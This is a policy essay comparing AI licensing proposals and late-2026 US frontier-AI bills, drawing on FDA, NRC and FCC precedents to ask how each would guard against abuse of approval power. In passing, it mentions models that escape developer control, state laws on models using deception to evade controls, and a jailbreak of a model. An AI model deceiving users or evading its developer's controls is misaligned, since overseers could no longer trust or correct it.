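In April 2024, the Center for AI Policy's *Model Legislation to Ensure Safer and Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence* announced the bill that Mowshowitz reviewed, which was a model for legislators to copy. The bill would create an agency under a single administrator, whom the president would appoint with the Senate's consent. A developer of a "high-concern" system would need separate permits for the hardware, for training, for holding the weights and for deployment. Three judges, picked at random from a group that the administrator appoints, would decide each application within 60 days. A developer that lost could go to an appeals board and then to the courts.

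In an emergency, the president could suspend permits, halt all frontier AI work or seize a model's weights. These powers would end after a year unless Congress extended them. For people who fear a coup, seizure is the most dangerous of the three because it would let the president use the model, while the other two would only stop it from being used. A more cautious bill would let the president stop a model but not run it.

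Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a group that opposes most AI regulation, called the bill the most authoritarian technology legislation he had read in his career. He objected most to clauses that protected the agency's rules from Congress and the courts. The Center for AI Policy published another model bill in 2025.

*A Narrow Path* (2024), a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, aims to prevent anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. Countries would first pass their own laws, including licenses for large models, and then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between countries from undoing those laws. The plan calls for national regulators to be independent of politicians, but it would also let them shut down projects, dissolve companies and auction their assets. Independence would be hard in China, where regulators answer to the Communist Party. Outside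 verification may be more realistic there, since international inspectors already visit Chinese civilian nuclear plants.

ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* proposes a US commission like the one that regulates financial markets. The president would nominate its members for staggered terms, and neither party could hold more than a bare majority of seats. The commission would license training runs above 10^25 operations, large data centers, and applications built on licensed models. Developers would have to declare what each application is for, and applications similar to ones already licensed would get automatic approval. Even so, licensing applications would give officials a say over what thousands of ordinary companies do with AI, which is a lot of power for a body whose purpose is to prevent human extinction.

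Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, would build the license into the hardware. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes chips that perform only a certain amount of computation before they need new permission from a "governor". If that amount is small, the governor can turn a model off by withholding the next permission. Buterin's weekly signature is similar but stops every company at once, whereas Aguirre's governor could choose which user to cut off. That makes it much more useful for stopping a single dangerous model, but the governor could also use it against a company it dislikes.

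Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, told Blumenthal's subcommittee in July 2023 that several secure, decentralized labs under multilateral oversight, rather than a single lab, should research defenses against dangerous AI. "AI and Catastrophic Risk", his essay in the *Journal of Democracy* that October, argues that if one government turned authoritarian and took over its lab, labs in other democracies would still have AI of similar strength to resist it. This works only if the labs stay roughly equal in capability, and each additional lab is another place from which someone could steal model weights.

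Other international plans divide the oversight itself among several bodies. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests a network of AI safety institutes able to pause development. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs et al., 2024) would have four separate bodies make political decisions, give scientific advice, monitor compliance and settle disputes. But it would allow very risky AI only in a single joint laboratory, the arrangement Bengio wants to avoid.

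### Criteria that applicants can read

Published criteria make favoritism easier to detect, and they let developers predict a decision before spending money. They fail if they are too vague for developers to make that prediction. The Center for AI Policy's bill listed many factors on which officials would score an application, but let the agency decide how to weigh them. Mowshowitz feared a company would buy expensive hardware, try to score as high as possible and then hope for approval. He would prefer definite requirements. But he also thinks developers could get around any precise set of rules, so a regulator that can't use its judgment would need much stricter rules to achieve the same safety.

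The FCC has used both measurable and unmeasurable criteria. In his Brookings essay, Wheeler recalls that any device that emits a radio signal has to meet technical standards, even a Tickle Me Elmo toy. Officials can hardly use these standards to punish a toy maker for its opinions, because any engineer can measure the signal. Broadcasters, however, have to serve "the public interest", which nobody can measure. A test of whether a model can break into a computer is more like the radio standards, while whether a model is "robustly aligned", one of the factors in the 2024 bill, is closer to the public interest standard.

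### Deadlines and reasons

Without a deadline, officials can refuse a license by not answering. The bill sets a deadline of 60 days per permit, but four permits in a row could still take 240 days, and a model could be out of date before its developer was allowed to sell it.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) shows that deadlines work. Since 1992, drug companies have paid the agency fees for reviews, and in return it has promised to decide most applications on time. The current deadlines are ten months for a standard new drug and six for a priority one, counted from the end of an initial 60-day check. Congress's auditors found that the median approval time for standard drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 in 2001.

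Hurried decisions may be worse, though. In a 2008 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, Daniel Carpenter, Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn found that drugs approved in the two months before a deadline were more likely than others to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data. An AI licensing body would face stronger pressure to hurry because its deadlines would be much shorter.

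The Nuclear Regulatory Commission long had the opposite problem and was slow to approve reactors. NuScale applied for approval of a small reactor design at the end of 2016 and didn't get certification until early 2023, after spending more than $500 million by its own account. The certification covered only the design, so a customer would still have needed a license to build and run a plant. In 2012, the commission authorized construction of new reactors for the first time since 1978, although weak demand and high costs explain much of that gap. The commission has become faster under pressure from Congress and the president. In December 2025, it finished its safety review of a TerraPower reactor in Wyoming about a year and a half after accepting the application.

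A law can also specify what happens if officials miss a deadline. For example, a company may start testing a new drug on people 30 days after it notifies the FDA unless the agency objects. A similar rule for AI would prevent officials from blocking a model by delaying their decision, but an overworked office could let a dangerous model through. The rule might suit small changes to models that already have a license.

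Officials can still play favorites by answering some applicants faster than others. In 2025 the FDA introduced vouchers that promise a decision within one or two months for drugs that serve national priorities, such as lower prices or production in the United States. A two-month lead matters a great deal in AI, so a similar fast lane could become the most valuable favor a licensing body can grant.

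Written reasons help a rejected applicant fix the problem and help a court decide whether the refusal was fair. They are less useful to outsiders if they stay secret. For many years the FDA didn't publish its letters refusing new drugs, so investors relied on what the companies told them. In 2015, FDA staff compared 61 of these letters with the companies' press releases and found that the releases contained only 14% of the agency's points. The FDA began publishing batches of the letters in 2025. An AI licensing body could also publish its refusal letters, after removing details that would help an attacker.

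### Narrow powers that run out

A statute can limit officials to considering a few dangers and forbid them to set conditions on a model's political content. That would outlaw the secret demands the Center for American Progress fears, but it wouldn't expose them. The statute could also require officials to publish every condition, though they could still make unrecorded demands by phone.

Expiry dates are meant to stop temporary powers from becoming permanent, but how well they work depends on who can extend the powers. Under a 1976 law, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it, and presidents have renewed the one declared in 1979 over the Iranian hostage crisis for more than four decades. The 2024 model bill is stricter because only Congress could extend an AI emergency. The bill would also need to stop a president from letting one emergency lapse and declaring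 another on the same facts.

Some proposals make rules easier to tighten than to relax. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would bar safety standards from ever falling below a level already set. The 2024 bill required the administrator to review every year whether the permit thresholds were adequate, and Mowshowitz complained that the review should also have covered whether they were still necessary. A one-way rule prevents companies from gradually persuading a regulator to weaken its standards. But if people have overestimated the danger, the standards will stay too strict until Congress passes a new law. An expiry date for the whole licensing system would force Congress to reconsider it, but a deadlocked Congress might let a necessary law lapse.

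### Appeals to a court

Courts can protect applicants from officials who break the rules if the law lets judges review decisions closely. The 2024 bill limited that review. When the agency made a rule stricter, a court could overturn it only if there was clear and convincing evidence that doing so would pose no major security risk, or that the agency had exceeded its authority. A developer could rarely prove the first, because nobody fully understands the technology. ARI would allow emergency orders when existing standards can't keep up with a threat, but would subject them to prompt judicial review. The FRONTIER Act would make the government justify such an order, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026).

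Appeals correct wrongful refusals but also give a dangerous model more chances to be approved. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each panel wrongly refuses a safe model 20% of the time and wrongly approves a dangerous one 10% of the time. If a developer can try three independent panels and needs only one approval, a safe model is refused by all three less than 1% of the time, but a dangerous one is approved 27% of the time. Mowshowitz thinks the bill had its priorities backwards. Criminal courts give defendants many protections because convicting an innocent person is the worst mistake, but he considers a wrongful approval worse in AI licensing. People who worry more about concentrated power than about dangerous AI would disagree. One compromise is to let a court send a refusal back for a new decision, but not grant the license itself.

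A court has undone political interference at the FDA. In December 2011 the agency was ready to let women of any age buy the Plan B morning-after pill without a prescription, but the health secretary, Kathleen Sebelius, overruled it. In April 2013 a federal judge found that her decision was politically motivated and scientifically unjustified, and ordered the agency to lift the restrictions. The ruling came 16 months after her decision, a delay that would be far too long for a frontier model.

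Procedures that protect a company can also keep a bad product on the market. In October 2020 the FDA proposed withdrawing Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, after a large trial found that it didn't work. The manufacturer was entitled to a hearing, and the drug stayed on the market until April 2023. For AI, it would be safer to let a stop order take effect immediately and have a judge review it within days.

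### Override by Congress

The Center for American Progress accepts that a president may need the power to restrict a model temporarily. It suggests disclosure and court review as safeguards, and that Congress might also be able to override any such restriction, including one on an open-weight model. Congress could then lift a restriction that is legal but unwise, which a court might have to leave in place.

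The president's veto limits Congress's power to override a restriction. The Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress can't cancel an executive decision by a vote of its own and must pass a law, which the president can veto. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared to pay for a border wall, but he vetoed the resolution, and Congress didn't have the two-thirds majorities needed to overrule him. An override is weakest against a president who wanted the restriction. If a restriction ends automatically unless Congress approves it, a president who wants to keep it needs a majority in Congress.

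Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can reject a new agency rule by a simple majority if the president agrees, and the agency may not issue substantially the same rule again. The 2024 model bill would have weakened this safeguard by treating a rule as new if it changed one important threshold or consequence by 20%. If Congress rejected a license threshold of 10^25 operations, the agency could have reissued the rule with a threshold of 1.2 × 10^25. Mowshowitz, who defended much of the bill, called this provision "clearly shenanigans" and wanted it removed.

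### Board members the president can fire

A board with several members makes it harder for one person to decide everything, and fixed terms prevent a new president from immediately replacing the whole board. Both safeguards depend on the president being unable to fire members over their votes, which is no longer a safe assumption after recent Supreme Court rulings.

In 1935 the Supreme Court allowed Congress to protect members of the Federal Trade Commission from being fired without good cause, and Congress gave many later agencies similar protection. In 2020 the Court held that Congress couldn't give the same protection to the single director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. The administrator in the 2024 model bill would also be a single head, so the president could probably fire him at will.

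Boards have become vulnerable too. President Trump fired Democratic members of several boards in 2025, without claiming that they had done anything wrong. In May the Supreme Court let him keep two of them out of office while they sued, and in July it did the same with three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission. In September it let him remove Rebecca Slaughter from the FTC and agreed to consider overruling the 1935 precedent, which also involved the FTC. When the justices heard her case in December 2025, most of them seemed inclined to side with the president. The Court had suggested that the Federal Reserve is different because of its structure and history, but an AI licensing body would be much more like the FTC than a central bank.

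By law, a president may remove members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but in June 2025 President Trump fired Christopher Hanson, a Democrat and former chairman, without giving any of these reasons. A few weeks earlier, Trump had ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months. Some of this speeding up may have been overdue, but a commissioner who thinks a reactor needs more study now also has to consider the risk of being fired.

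The party balance in ControlAI's plan has a similar weakness, because a limit on how many seats the president's party may hold doesn't force the president to fill the others. Only one Democrat was left on the FCC when it ordered the early review of ABC's licenses.

A board also needs its own money and staff. Poland's planned AI regulator would be a board that includes representatives of the competition, finance, broadcasting and telecoms authorities, according to the Blavatnik School of Government's *The AI Act's enforcement gap*. The government first intended a fully independent agency. The finance ministry objected to the cost, and the board will now depend on the digital ministry for operational support, according to interface, a think tank. ControlAI would fund its American commission through fees from the companies it licenses. That would make it harder for politicians to underfund the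 commission, but its budget would depend on a few AI companies.

### Staff, whistleblowers and testers

Bans on moving between a regulator and the companies it licenses are meant to keep officials from doing favors for future employers. The 2024 bill would have barred people from senior posts if they had worked at a frontier developer in the previous three years or owned AI stocks, and barred senior officials from lobbying for three years after they left. Mowshowitz worried that this was too harsh. Moves from the FDA to industry show why someone might still want such a ban. The journalist Charles Piller reported in *Science* in 2018 that, of 16 FDA medical examiners who had worked on 28 drug approvals and then left the agency, 11 went to work for or advise companies they had recently regulated. This doesn't prove that any of them approved a bad drug. Experts outside the AI industry are scarce,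 so a ban with no exceptions could leave the regulator with honest officials who don't understand what developers tell them.

Whistleblowers can reveal what published documents leave out, such as a secret political demand or a manipulated test. In 2004 the FDA safety officer David Graham told the Senate that his agency had failed to act on the dangers of the painkiller Vioxx. A draft of the Great American AI Act would entitle company employees who suffer retaliation to reinstatement and double back pay, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*. Officials inside a licensing body would need protection too, and theirs could be weaker. Federal employees take many retaliation complaints to the Merit Systems Protection Board. After Trump removed one of its members in 2025, the board lacked enough members to decide cases for months. Secrecy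 laws also bar employees from giving a newspaper the results of a classified hacking test.

Separating the people who test a model from those who decide on its license makes it harder to adjust the results to fit a political decision. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends that the British government's AI testing institute be independent but not become a regulator. Under ARI's blueprint, by contrast, the government would set the standards and, at least at first, do most of the checking itself. Later it would assign a private verifier to each area of risk. That would prevent developers from choosing a lenient verifier, but officials could choose one that will give the answer they want.

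Independent advice also has to be public. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter*, which looks to the FDA as a model for regulating AI, mentions outside advisory committees among the tools available to agencies. In November 2020, none of the 11 members of an FDA advisory committee voted to accept the main evidence that the Alzheimer's drug aducanumab worked. The agency approved the drug anyway the following June, and three committee members resigned. The committee couldn't stop the approval, but its vote was public, so doctors and insurers knew how doubtful the evidence was. Many refused to prescribe or pay for the drug, and its maker discontinued it in 2024.

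### Help for small applicants

Lower fees reduce the advantage licensing gives large companies. The FDA charges more than $4 million to review a typical new drug application but can waive the fee for a small company's first application. The NRC bills applicants around $300 per hour of staff review time, and Congress decided in 2024 to cut that rate roughly in half for developers of advanced reactors. The 2024 AI bill would have exempted research and open-source projects from fees and offered support to small businesses.

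But the fee is usually a small part of the cost, and the bill would have scored applicants on their resources and reputation, which favors large companies. It would help startups more if the government ran the expensive tests for free and handled applications in the order they arrived. Officials could also publish any general guidance they give to one company, so that large developers don't learn the rules before everyone else, as they did with the White House framework in 2026.

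### Rules that the executive ignores

Decentralists can reply that these safeguards exist only in statute, and that the people who most fear a licensing body have the least reason to trust them. Order 14409 disclaimed any mandatory license for AI models, and ten days later the government used export controls to take Fable off the market. Hanson lost his job despite the law protecting him. Another law requires a president to give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before firing an inspector general, the official who investigates misconduct inside an agency. In January 2025 Trump fired more than a dozen without doing so. A judge ruled in September that this was illegal but didn't reinstate them.

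Supporters of licensing can answer that a president who ignores the law is dangerous with or without an AI license, as the events of 2026 showed. This is part of the case for legislation. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considers the Great American AI Act the best federal plan for frontier AI safety so far, though he thinks its sweeping override of state laws would make it harmful on balance. Mowshowitz similarly hates emergency powers but thinks a president would stop a truly dangerous model anyway, so he would rather have a procedure set by law.

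This answer is strongest for rules that a developer can quickly enforce in court, as Anthropic did against the Pentagon, and weaker for rules that depend on the president respecting them, such as limits on whom he may fire. A cautious legislator would therefore rely more on safeguards that take effect when officials do nothing, such as orders that expire automatically. Even those safeguards only work if the developer is willing to use its rights, and OpenAI was not when officials asked it to hold back GPT-5.6.

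## How the American bills of late 2026 would share out the power to approve

Three bills in Congress would give the Commerce Department explicit legal power over the release of frontier models, in place of the requests and export controls it relied on in 2026. Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act the day before. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is a revised version of a bill that Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July with her support.

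The table combines the comparison that Hashim and colleagues published on December 4 with the sponsors' own descriptions.

| | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (draft) | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Schiff (Democrat) | Beyer and Jacobs (Democrats), Maloy (Republican) | Trahan (Democrat) |
| Who is covered | Developers of advanced models | Developers of frontier models | The largest developers, with duties that grow with size |
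| Who tests | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organizations |
| Rule for release | Developer needs approval first | Model must meet government standards; the Commerce secretary may block it | No binding federal safety standards; the government may block a dangerous model |
| Who decides | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department |
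| Who can appeal | The developer, in court | The developer, in court; sponsors promise due process | The developer, in court; the government must justify an emergency order |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The row on appeals is based partly on general law. A company can normally ask a federal court to review an agency's final decision, unless Congress has limited that right.

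### When officials do nothing

Of the three bills, only MONITOR is plainly a licensing law. A developer would have to wait for approval, so an official could hold up a model by leaving the application unanswered. Under FRONTIER, the developer could go ahead unless the government ordered it to stop, and a court could review that order.

SAFE falls between the two. It doesn't require a permit as such, but government evaluators would test each model before the company released it or even used it internally. An understaffed testing office could therefore delay a model even if nobody decided to block it.

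Hashim and colleagues mention no deadline for a decision under any of the bills. Courts can order a federal agency to act if it has delayed unreasonably, but they have often let agencies take years. A deadline also has a drawback if the agency can't meet it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines another proposal, in which the Commerce Department's testing body, CAISI, would have to evaluate each frontier model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute concludes that the strength of such a rule depends on CAISI's capacity to keep up.

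### How dangerous is dangerous enough?

Under SAFE, the Commerce secretary could block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous. The standard is broad, and judges would probably hesitate to overrule a secretary who said a model failed it. The secretary would also have an emergency power, which the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes more narrowly as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Companies that broke the rules would pay civil penalties.

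Anthropic has privately offered Congress a much tighter standard. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a confidential draft under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. If Anthropic's account of the Fable 5 jailbreak is right, officials could not have met that test in June.

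Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, objects that the draft would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. People who mainly worry about officials' power would count that in the draft's favor. But a narrow standard protects developers only if Commerce can't use export controls instead whenever it fails to meet that standard.

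FRONTIER relies mostly on disclosure. Developers would publish safety frameworks, report on their models before deployment and notify the government of serious incidents. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis of the July version on the forum LessWrong, calls it "a visibility bill at heart", with an emergency power added. The July bill tied coverage to how much a developer spends on AI research, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). That test would cover a company with a large research budget even if its models took relatively little computing to train, but not a small follower that reached a dangerous capability at low cost.

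Of the bills, SAFE would regulate how companies do research most closely. CAISI could require developers to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the resources that go into them. It could also require a certain level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. The bill would make developers liable for unintended harm their models did to third parties.

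These powers could reduce concentration or increase it. A limit on automated research would slow the feedback loop that lets insiders extend their lead over everyone else, and tests before internal use would let the government see models that companies keep to themselves. But officials who can demand limits on growth could set a lower one for a company they dislike. A developer held to slower growth than its competitors would fall behind the frontier even if officials approved every model it submitted. A cautious legislator would want any limit to apply equally to all developers at the same level of capability.

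### What private verifiers add

MONITOR and FRONTIER would leave the testing to independent verification organizations, private bodies that the government approves. One supporter of FRONTIER, quoted by Capitol Releases, argues that nobody can write perfect rules and freeze them in place, and that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work better. Private bodies can pay engineers more than the civil service. If there are several, they may also try different methods and catch different faults.

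A private verifier is also harder for a president to control. Suppose a verifier finds that a model can't help anyone make a pathogen, and officials refuse to approve the model because they say it can. The developer could take the verifier's report to court. But the verifier only tests models, and the government still decides whether to approve them. If the law let Commerce reject a model that had passed every test, private testing would mainly force officials to find an excuse that the tests didn't contradict. To take real power away from officials, a law would have to let a developer release any model that passed unless the government could prove a specific danger.

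The weakness of private verification is that developers may be paying the verifiers who assess them. The June draft that preceded FRONTIER would have had large developers hire their own verifiers. Anthropic's draft would also let developers pay, provided that the payment "is not contingent on the evaluations' results". This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a developer could still respond to an unfavorable one by hiring a different verifier the next year.

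Suppose, with invented numbers, that a verifier earns $10 million a year from a developer and hopes to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report with a one-in-two chance of losing the client would cost the verifier $25 million on average. A lenient report with a one-in-500 chance of a scandal that destroys the verifier's $500 million business would cost it $1 million on average, so a verifier that cares only about money should be lenient. A small market makes the problem worse. If six frontier developers pay equal fees and each of three verifiers serves two of them, a verifier loses half its income when one client leaves.

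An experiment in India suggests a remedy. Factories in Gujarat have to hire private auditors to measure their pollution, and the auditors had been systematically reporting readings just below the legal limit. In a 2013 study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics*, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to change how a random group of factories was audited. The researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory met the standard, and the factories polluted less.

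Commerce could copy most of this by charging every developer a levy, drawing verifiers by lot and repeating a sample of their tests. The random draw would also prevent officials from choosing a verifier that would give them the answer they wanted. The repeat tests would be harder to copy, because two competent teams may honestly disagree about whether a model would deceive its users, whereas an engineer can measure the smoke from a chimney again and get nearly the same number.

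### Government testers inside the companies

SAFE avoids the problem of the paying client because the government would do the testing itself. But the testers would then work in the same department as the person who can block a release. A secretary who wanted to stop a model for political reasons could pressure the testers, and there might be no outside report to contradict their findings.

Evaluators who work inside a company can also come to see things as the company does. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York stationed examiners in the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. In 2009 it asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine why its supervision had failed, and he found that the examiners had deferred too much to the banks. One manager told him, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in." One manager's memory is weak evidence, but AI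 evaluators would be in much the same position and might need the company's engineers to explain what they were looking at. Rotating them between companies every few months would help, although they would then know each company less well.

Private verifiers could also face this problem. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas he had heard. A private monitor would have two reasons to go easy on a company if they worked in its offices and it paid their employer.

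A legislator could combine the two systems. Private verifiers could do most of the testing while CAISI kept enough staff to repeat some of it, so that each could expose the other's mistakes or favoritism. This would cost more, and someone would have to decide what happens when they disagree. If both had to approve a model, fewer dangerous models would be approved, but more safe models would be held back.

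### States that require no permission

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift. The June draft, the Great American AI Act, would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. Carson, an opponent, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) that the draft would turn the current floor for state legislation into "a federal ceiling". The July version of FRONTIER narrowed the override to three functions.

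State laws share out the power to restrict models, but not the power to approve them. If a captured federal regulator approved everything, California could still demand more from developers. But if the Commerce secretary refused a safe model because its maker had criticized the president, California couldn't get it released. The developer would need a court or Congress to overturn the refusal.

The disclosure laws of California, New York and Illinois let a developer release a model without asking for approval. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 1, 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *California's Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025) summarizes it as requiring large AI companies to report safety standards and catastrophic risks. Under SB 53, a company must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent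 danger. New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours. Illinois's law also requires a yearly audit.

The effect of such laws depends heavily on how they define an incident. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared the June federal draft with the laws of California and New York. The federal draft would have counted some incidents in which nobody was hurt, while the state definitions generally require actual harm. But the states also count cases in which a model uses deception to evade its developer's controls, which the federal draft left out. Companies would therefore have had to report different events to different governments.

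An official who wanted to punish a developer could do little with these laws, even if the developer were reckless. California can fine a company up to $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for these companies, and must first show that the company broke a rule.

The legislators who wrote the state laws seem to agree that disclosure isn't enough on its own. The office of Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, announced a letter he signed with the legislators who wrote the New York and Illinois laws. They called on frontier developers to agree immediately on a common framework for pacing their work and to let third parties verify it, while governments catch up.

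### Too much power, or too little?

Opponents of licensing have the most reason to dislike MONITOR, because it would make permanent the government approvals that companies faced in 2026 and apply them to every advanced model, including those that raised no particular concern. Waiting for approval could also shrink American developers' lead over foreign ones. A review as long as the 60 days in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would nearly match the 64 days by which the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the public frontier at its release. American customers might be able to download a comparable foreign model at about the time the American one went on sale. The lead would shrink less if foreign developers depend on studying American models, because they would then be delayed too.

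Another complaint is that developers could face too many regulators. Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, supported the July version of FRONTIER because it would set uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork", according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. The revised bills give up that uniformity. If several states added their own tests, a small developer would have to pay for all of them, a fixed cost that favors incumbents. Legislators who want both competition and strong state powers could let one set of test results satisfy every government that requires testing.

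Safety groups criticize the bills from the other side. On September 16, more than a dozen organizations, including Consumer Reports, Common Cause and the Future of Life Institute, sent Senate leaders a letter, published by ARI (2026). They made three minimum demands: the government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards, independent audits should be mandatory, and states should keep the right to go further. SAFE would meet the first demand, but FRONTIER would not. SAFE's government evaluators would be independent of the companies but not of the president.

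Hashim and colleagues think SAFE's biggest weakness is that most of it would take effect only after 18 months. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling sixfold a year, matching a model that costs $100 million to train when the bill passes would cost about $7 million by the time the main rules applied. The emergency power would be available almost at once. For a year and a half, the secretary could therefore halt models before most of the standards and tests meant to guide him applied, a situation close to that of June 2026 except that Congress would have approved it.

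### Prospects

Congress is unlikely to pass any of these bills in 2026. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bills it hasn't passed by then will lapse, so sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor by mid-September.

Democrats take control of Congress in January, which helps all three bills because their main sponsors are Democrats, but the bills will still need Republican support. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, and a president who has repeatedly said that he doesn't license AI could veto a law that does. SAFE has one Republican sponsor and MONITOR has none. FRONTIER had Republican support in July, but Obernolte has not signed on to the new version. Trahan says they are still talking. LawAI had urged Congress to narrow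 the June draft's override of state laws and strengthen the federal powers. It also describes Obernolte as a longtime advocate of overriding state laws, so the change that won over critics of the draft may have lost the bill its leading Republican.

A compromise could come from the Senate instead. In September, Stan reported that the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz were negotiating a bill with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. It would let the government block unsafe models, let companies challenge a block in federal court, and require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The senators disagreed over who should run the tests, and Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. The bill would also override state laws, an approach that the safety groups and all three newer bills reject.

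The timing may make an agreement easier. If SAFE became law after July 20, 2027, most of its rules would take effect under the president who takes office in January 2029. Neither party knows who that will be, so legislators have a reason to write limits they would want if the other side won. The emergency power is the exception, because the current administration would be the first to use it.
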